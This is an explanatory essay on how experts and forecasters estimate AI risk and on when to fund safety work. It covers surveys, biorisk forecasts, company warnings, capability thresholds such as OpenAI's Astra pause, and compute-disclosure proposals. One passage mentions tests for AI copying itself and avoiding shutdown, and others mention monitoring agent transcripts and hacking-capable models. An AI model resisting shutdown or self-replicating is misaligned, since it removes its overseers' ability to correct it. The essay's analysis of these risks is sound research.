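AI Impacts' 2023 survey reached a much larger group and asked some respondents for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high figures, so a journalist can report either of two quite different numbers as the average researcher's estimate.

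Many respondents were both optimistic and worried. Grace and colleagues report that 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of all respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

Some researchers refused to take part in AI Impacts' survey because of its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people invited, and he declined. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions took the perspective of people who expect AI to cause doom. If many others declined for the same reason, the survey would overstate researchers' concern. AI Impacts ran the survey again in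 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written before those results came out, the survey's leader argues that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings.

Self-selection can produce much larger differences than the one Dietterich feared. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a similar question before the speakers began, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The event took place more than two years after the researchers' survey and the wording differed slightly, but the gap is probably mainly due to worried people going to events about AI risk.

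Experts also differ in how well they know the arguments for AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) presents a survey in which many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas. These experts might worry more if they knew the arguments. But people may study the arguments because they are already worried, in which case teaching the arguments to everyone else would change fewer minds than safety researchers hope.

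### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI risk. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to locate their disagreement. The participants read, wrote and talked for eight weeks. The typical sceptic worked 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31.

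These were the groups' median answers:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

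Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Both sides agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. But they disagreed about how soon it would go far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The two groups also started from different precedents. Sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as humans were for large mammals on most continents. The concerned participants also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did, who thought them a poor guide to the future. One reader replied that people who predict a break with history have to rely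 on theory. Another objected that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even if they are necessary.

Participants looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even learning the answer to this question would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

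Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, shows why evidence has so little effect on such a disagreement. It works with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose both groups see a warning sign that they agree is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Multiplying each group's odds by ten raises the sceptics' probability from 0.12% to about 1.2% and the concerned group's from 20% to 71%. Both groups have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. Starting from 0.12%, the sceptics would need evidence about 200 times as likely in the catastrophic world as in the other to reach 20%.

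The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the study can't show how much of their disagreement comes from their roles. But the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly is probably linked to their work as forecasters. Superforecasters earn their reputations mainly on questions about the next year or two, when it is usually correct to predict no sudden change. The habit of making such predictions could make them better at judging most risks but worse at judging an unprecedented one.

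### How an error about capability becomes an error about risk

Some risks depend on abilities that researchers can test. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

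The median respondent expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but when the institute and the nonprofit SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model, they found that it had already done so.

Suppose one expert gave a 10% chance that AI would pass this threshold in time to affect her forecast. Her overall estimate of 0.3% would then combine 1.5% if AI passed it with about 0.17% if it did not:

0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% ≈ 0.3%

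When she learns that AI has passed, her estimate should rise fivefold to 1.5%. Even if she was right about terrorists, laboratories and vaccines, her error about AI made her estimate of the danger far too low. Superforecasters' risk estimates followed much the same pattern as the experts', so both groups made this mistake.

Safeguards could remove most of the extra risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts' median risk estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also made their models harder to jailbreak and kept them from being freely downloaded, and if sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

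But the experts could have been wrong about what passing the test would mean. One of the researchers on a later trial explains in a post for METR (2026) that o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, yet nobody knew whether it could help a beginner do laboratory work. In summer 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. A random half could use AI models as well as the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the results with forecasts of how many novices would complete all three:

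| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time people expected too much of AI. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the largest errors, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. But there were only 17 virologists, so the differences between groups could be due to chance.

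After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates moved closer together. The months of debate about extinction had not brought estimates closer together. Here the forecasters had a result that was relevant to the risk and hard to dispute.

The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about late-2026 models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI helped novices outperform experts on biology tasks done on a computer. Both findings could be right if AI supplies knowledge more easily than manual skill.

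Role also seems to matter less when people work from the same detailed account of a danger. For GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed an estimate of deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers, and the two groups' median estimates were similar. But they had read the author's reasoning first, which may have made their answers more alike.

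### Are company warnings advertising?

A company that warns its product could endanger humanity is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. Bareis considers it dubious that the people building these systems became the ones stressing their catastrophic risks, and notes that none of the companies paused development after the open letters of 2023. Talk of doom attracts the attention and venture capital that start-ups need.

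Belsunces Gonçalves adds a political motive. He calls fears of extinction "wishful worries", David Brock's term for problems that would be nice to have compared with today's real ones. He argues that such fears distract from present harms and make technology leaders look like guardians of the future, which helps justify leaving them in control of AI. Sam Altman could profit from both the problem and a proposed solution, because he also helped found Worldcoin, a company that offers a way to manage identity and money in a world transformed by AI.

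But people with no AI product to sell have given figures similar to those of company leaders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 20% from Yoshua Bengio, 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, and 10–25% from Dario Amodei. These estimates don't all refer to the same outcome. In an interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Amodei was talking about something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", including through the actions of people and states. This makes his estimate more comparable to the tournament experts' 12% for catastrophe than to their 3% for extinction.

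Critics may reply that these people influence one another. Bareis points out that many signatories of the 2023 letters share a philosophy, longtermism, that gives great weight to humanity's distant future. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. Still, their agreement is hard to explain as advertising, because Bengio and Hinton would gain nothing from OpenAI's or Anthropic's sales.

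A warning can also hurt the company that issues it, because officials may act on it. The Center for American Progress traces the June 2026 executive order on frontier models to Anthropic's announcement about Mythos. Ten days after the order, the government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Anthropic may not have foreseen this, but a company that wanted only publicity could have made a claim less likely to invite restrictions.

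Outsiders can also check the announcement more directly, because it was about what a model could already do. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that it supported the warning at least in part. If the warning had been only advertising, outsiders should have found an ordinary model.

You can't infer a company's motive from the accuracy of its warning. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos, but it also got a lot of attention, and in June it put a model of the same class on general sale with extra safeguards. Either a cautious company or one skilled at marketing might have done this. For someone deciding how urgently to patch a hospital's computers, though, the accuracy of the warning matters more than the reason for it.

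### Interests behind other estimates

Investors who play risk down also have something to gain. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting preventable deaths a form of murder. His firm invests in AI companies, which strict regulation could make less valuable. His claim also assumes that AI will prevent many deaths and that slowing it would not prevent more, which nobody can yet check. Anyone who distrusts Amodei's 10–25% estimate because he runs an AI company has at least as much reason to distrust Andreessen's reassurance because of his investments.

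Working for an AI company doesn't push everyone's estimate of risk in the same direction. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, considers the risk of an existential catastrophe effectively zero. He and Amodei both had careers and money tied to AI, so those interests alone can't explain why their estimates differ so much.

Academic critics compete for attention too. A scholar who studies misinformation or the power of large companies has reason to resent headlines about extinction, and may be right that officials are neglecting her subject. But neither Bareis nor Belsunces Gonçalves estimates how likely a catastrophe is. Bareis thinks promoters of hype don't care whether their claims are true, but those claims could still be true. Belsunces Gonçalves treats AGI as technically infeasible, so his case for dismissing the danger weakens as AI systems become more capable.

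Safety organisations depend on donors who believe the danger is serious, and their staff have often built careers on that belief. Even the adversarial collaboration had such a link, because Open Philanthropy paid for it and its employees recommended some of the concerned participants. One reader of the results observed that people worried about AI, if they are right, are among the most important people in history, while superforecasters lose little by admitting a mistake. Such motives could keep estimates high without anyone being dishonest. But Active Site, which exists to evaluate the dangers of AI in biology, published a trial in which AI gave novices no significant help with the main laboratory tasks. That result deserves extra weight because it made the organisation's own subject look less urgent.

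## How distorted expectations mistime safety investment

Someone who judges the dangers of AI correctly can still prepare for them at the wrong time. Researchers may need years to work out how to monitor AI agents or stop a model from helping to make a weapon, and companies then need time to apply the results. Researchers who start very early may design safeguards for systems that nobody builds, but safeguards that are ready only after a dangerous system is in use may come too late to help.

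### Acting before anyone knows enough

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described this problem as the "dilemma of control". While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that writers often cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work, including his remedies. Collingridge wanted people to favour decisions they could reverse and to keep several technical options open. On this view, many small units are more flexible than a few very large ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure. AI companies that sign data-centre leases of up to 30 years are going against this advice.

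*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, argues that the tension between knowledge and control goes deeper than the order of events, which Collingridge stressed. AI illustrates this because developers release new models every few months, so people already depend on older systems while knowing little about the newest ones.

Early safety work sometimes fits the systems that are later built. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do backflips by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips looked better. Five years later, OpenAI used a later version of this method to train ChatGPT. Other early work became less relevant. Around 2015, many safety researchers worried about how to load human values into a machine that knew nothing of them. Language models then learned a great deal about human values from text, and the harder problem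 became getting them to act on those values reliably.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made a case for early work that doesn't require anyone to think AI will probably come soon. If human-level AI takes 50 years, a great many people will have time to work on its safety, so one more researcher today adds little. If it takes ten, only the people working now can help. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"):

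value of soon work ÷ value of later work = relative probability × relative usefulness of today's work × (later resources ÷ soon resources)

By the median estimates of people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, AI was less than a quarter as likely to come soon as later, but an extra unit of work on the soon case was still worth about three times as much as one on the later case (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3).

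This assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much others do later. When Cotton-Barratt assumed instead that early work attracts more work and the field keeps growing exponentially, the ratio fell to 0.66, which favours work on later AI. Each figure rested on guesses from five to eight people, whose estimates of the resources ratio alone ranged from 1.4 to 30. He concluded only that both cases deserve attention and that people may be neglecting the early one.

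### A rule for when to finish

Cotton-Barratt's models compare kinds of work but don't give a date. To find one, suppose a safeguard has to be ready for a dangerous capability whose arrival date is unknown. Let c be the loss for each year that the safeguard is finished before the capability arrives, including money spent too soon and a design that fits less well. Let D be the loss for each year that the capability exists without the safeguard.

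Now suppose the planner considers finishing a day later. If the danger still hasn't arrived, she saves a day's worth of c. If it has, she pays a day's worth of D. Let F(s) be the chance that the danger has arrived by date s. Postponing is worthwhile as long as D × F(s) is smaller than c × (1 − F(s)), so the best finishing date is the one at which they are equal:

F(s) = c / (c + D)

She should start earlier by the lead time, which is how long the work takes. Shopkeepers face the same calculation when they order newspapers without knowing how many they will sell.

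If being a year late is nine times as bad as being a year early, c = 1 and D = 9, so the safeguard should be ready by the time there is a 1/(1 + 9) = 10% chance that the danger has arrived. Suppose the arrival date follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 years from now and a standard deviation of 4, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between years 6 and 14. The 10% point is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, at 10 − 1.28 × 4 = 4.9 years. If the work takes three years, it should start 1.9 years from now, about eight years before the danger is expected.

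Planners with mistaken beliefs would choose other dates. In this table, costs are in units of c, so 7.0 is as bad as having a safeguard ready seven years early:

| What the planner believes | Finishing date | Real chance of being late | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth (mean 10, deviation 4) | Year 4.9 | 10% | 7.0 |
| Right mean, too certain (deviation 2) | Year 7.4 | 26% | 8.9 |
| Arrival five years too late (mean 15) | Year 9.9 | 49% | 15.5 |
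| Arrival five years too early (mean 5) | At once | Under 1% | 10.1 |

The overconfident planner's average forecast is exactly right, so a survey that compared only medians would not reveal her error. But the rule depends on the early tail of the distribution, and her false certainty removes most of that tail. She finishes in year 7.4 because she thinks there is only a 10% chance of an earlier arrival, when the chance is really 26%. This matters in practice if the managers who set budgets have fewer doubts than the researchers who report to them, as MacKenzie's certainty trough suggests.

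In this example, forecasting a date that is too late does the most damage, adding 8.4 to the cost of the best plan, compared with 3.1 for a date that is too early. Researchers, superforecasters and the public have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would grow, which is the more damaging error. But a model doesn't necessarily become dangerous on the date it passes a test. In Active Site's laboratory trial, for instance, forecasters expected AI to help novices much more than it did.

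The asymmetry also depends on lateness being much worse than earliness:

| Expected cost | D = 9 | D = 3 | D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs | 7.0 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Too certain | 8.9 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Five years too late | 15.5 | 9.7 | 5.4 |
| Five years too early | 10.1 | 7.9 | 5.4 |

When D equals c, the planner aims for the middle of the distribution. Forecasts that are too early and too late are then equally harmful, and false certainty does no harm because narrowing the distribution doesn't move its middle. Someone who considers the danger small could therefore agree with everyone else about dates and still reasonably start much later, so arguments over when to fund safety work are often partly about D.

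### What the rule leaves out

For some dangers, the whole loss, L, comes at once. If a model's first release lets someone start an epidemic, a safeguard finished a month later is about as useless as one finished five years later. The planner should finish when the chance that the danger arrives in the coming year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, reaches c/L. If L is as bad as finishing 50 years early, the threshold is a 2% annual chance, which the distribution above reaches a little before year 3.

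A planner who follows the rule will also usually look wrong. In the main example, her safeguard is ready before the danger nine times out of ten, and in those cases it sits unused for almost six years on average, during which critics can call it a waste. Cotton-Barratt predicted that if someone gives early AI a 1% chance and it doesn't come early, people will think afterwards that the chance was practically zero. He also warned that if work on early AI grew too large and sounded too confident, it could "look silly" when nothing happened, making it harder to get attention for AI that arrived later.

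OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the usual example of such a false alarm. In February 2019 the company announced the language model, which could write fairly coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. Many researchers mocked the decision as a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

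GPT-2 was harmless by later standards, but OpenAI had presented the staged release partly as practice for more dangerous models, and the nine-month delay did little damage. OpenAI was also right that machines would soon produce convincing text cheaply and in huge quantities. It is harder to say how much credibility the company lost. Anyone who remembered GPT-2 had some reason to doubt Anthropic when it withheld Mythos seven years later, although Anthropic's warning proved at least partly true.

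Lost credibility should be counted in c. If it raised c from 1 to 3, the best finishing date in the example would move from year 4.9 to year 7.3. But research on a safeguard doesn't require a public alarm. A funder can pay for work on an early danger while saying plainly that the danger is unlikely, which should prevent most of the loss of credibility.

Expectations can also change when a technology arrives. In the earlier example of investment feedback, public enthusiasm brought the arrival forward from year 10 to year 8.5. A planner who ignored this and still finished in year 4.9 would have an 18% chance of being late instead of 10%.

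Waiting has a benefit that the rule ignores, because people may learn more about the danger in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new, faster-improving one. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely:

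odds of disaster after t years = starting odds × e^(−λt)

Here λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would become apparent if one were coming. If the chance that one is coming starts at 20% and λ = 0.1, ten years without any sign of it reduce that chance to about 8%. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as confidence grows.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption, if the potential damage is large. A more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong, and when future gains are enormous, a short delay loses only a small part of them. Companies adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. Industry-specific taxes could correct this. Where such taxes aren't feasible, a government could keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

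This argument supports delaying the use of AI, which gives safety researchers more time, but it doesn't support delaying their research. The model also assumes that people learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology, on the grounds that they can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. If some harms appear only when millions of AI agents interact, people would learn less while adoption is slow. Ten years of using weak AI models without incident may also reveal little about strong ones.

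### What companies, governments and donors spend

Nobody publishes a reliable total for AI safety spending, and companies decide for themselves what to count. Anthropic has given one of the few figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July 2026, and that AI-led research took about 12%.

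IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) relays Anthropic's caveat that safety research often needs much less computing than training a frontier model, so the 6% share doesn't measure the company's whole safety effort. Much of that effort is monitoring, in which Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week and people review roughly the 50 most serious. The figure for one week may also be atypical. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if AI developers coordinated to slow down.

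Publications give another rough measure. A LessWrong post, *how much of ai labs research is safety*, found that safety's share of Anthropic's published research had clearly fallen. The post acknowledges that the company may be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams publish more.

Promises of future spending are even less reliable. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team that would work out how to control AI much more intelligent than humans. The team broke up in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team never received that share. Staff can also leave quickly. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, describes researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigning within about a week in February 2026.

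Roughly 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 of them on technical research and the rest on policy and other subjects. That was up from around 400 in 2022, but fewer than the number of Anthropic employees who answered the company's August 2026 survey. These counts depend heavily on who qualifies, because an engineer who protects a company's servers from theft may do as much for safety as someone with "alignment" in her job title.

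Governments started late and spent modestly. In 2023, Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The following year, the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute. The big technology companies are expected to spend about $2 billion a day in 2026. Governments don't need to spend nearly that much, because testing a model costs far less than building one, but $10 million would be small even for an institute that only ran tests.

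Philanthropists started earlier, when total spending on AI safety was only about $9 million a year (the 2017 figure). By February 2025, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on a single call for technical research proposals. Much of this money now depends on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Their employees and the OpenAI Foundation have much of their wealth in AI, and he suspects that major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz do too. One commenter reported an estimate from Claude that such a crash had a 10% chance of happening, but the commenter would have guessed higher.

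Another commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety money would be worth less in a world where AI had disappointed. That is reasonable if prices fall because progress has stopped. But share prices and capabilities have moved separately since 2022, so counter-hype could cut safety funding while models kept improving. In a boom, donors have the most to give when expectations are already high, which may be too late for work that must start well before the danger arrives. A fund that sold some AI shares in good years and spent the money steadily would depend less on market sentiment.

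*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how an AI company should find computing power for more safety research during a period of very rapid progress. The company can take it from customers or from its research on capabilities. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but postpones the benefits. Which source requires the smaller sacrifice depends on how much customers gain when the company reaches the end of that period.

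Under Gan's main assumptions, the company should do most of the customer-funded safety work early. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. Either way, it removes about half of the cumulative hazard, so people who disagree about the size of the risk could still agree on the policy. Committing computing power before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside in the model, unless the safety work speeds up capabilities. However, the size of the benefit depends on how much safety research reduces the danger, which Gan has to assume because nobody has measured it.

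### Acting on measurements instead of dates

Companies can reduce their dependence on forecasts by promising to act when a model reaches a measured level of ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both do this by naming dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that a model needs once it has them. A company can make such a promise without deciding whether the capability will arrive in 2027 or 2040, so sceptics and enthusiasts can both accept it.

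The company still needs to forecast how fast the ability will grow while it builds the safeguard. Suppose the ability doubles every six months and the safeguard takes a year to build. The trigger must then be no higher than a quarter of the dangerous level. If the ability starts doubling every three months, the same trigger gives only six months' warning.

Real measures can move at least this fast. According to IT之家, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and about 26% in August. Claude models also did the grading, so the figures are approximate. But a company that had waited for 1% to begin a year's work would have been only about halfway through when the share reached 26%.

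OpenAI's Astra model tested such a commitment that summer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the unfinished model and paused some of its work. Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*, reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for concern, a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the "critical" threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

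The commitment led a company in a close race to stop training its best models for two weeks. OpenAI also acted before it was sure, which fits the timing rule if missing a danger is far worse than pausing unnecessarily.

But the warning came when the model was already in training, so OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards in weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the same time, and that its new monitoring carried a computing overhead of about 20%. Rules written before anyone had seen such a model probably did need revision. Even so, it is hard to hold a company to a limit that it revises just as it reaches it. Voss (2026) makes a similar charge against Anthropic in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, an article on a small news site, saying that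 competition led the company to weaken its scaling policy in February 2026.

Companies and outsiders can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy sets one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when its models are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November 2026, the company wrote in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same week. Its main finding, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

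*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the line. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, that the details could help other developers speed up, is fair, but the public still has to rely on a summary of the evidence about a promise Anthropic made to it.

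Cotra's calculation suggests how quickly such a threshold could shorten the available time. AI progress comes from more computing as well as better algorithms, so doubling its overall pace might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two contribute equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged how much time AI saved them, so the closeness of these two figures is weaker support than it looks.

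If AI speeds up safety research just as much, lead times will shrink too, and an early trigger may still leave enough time. Safety research could gain more, since its experiments often need less computing. But some of it depends on people reading results and deciding whether to trust a system, which is hard to hand over to that same system.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing triggers on pretraining loss, among other measures. Companies would adopt common limits, and none would cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it falls as models improve. Researchers can forecast a model's strength from it, which could provide an earlier warning than the one for Astra. Kaplan, Pachocki's counterpart at Anthropic, welcomes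 the idea and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit while making its models far better at hacking.

Some safety promises still have calendar dates, and companies can move those too. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" safety research from mid-May to the end of September because it wanted the resources for another safety goal. It also decided not to set a new goal for data retention, saying that other internal processes would provide enough pressure. Anthropic announced both decisions, and they may have been sensible, but outsiders could not check the reasons.

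In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and have independent auditors check the reports. He argues that almost any agreement to slow AI development would need such checks, because a company could otherwise break it on unmonitored computers. Auditors would still have to decide what counts as safety research, and a company under pressure to raise its 6% could do so most easily by relabelling work it already does.
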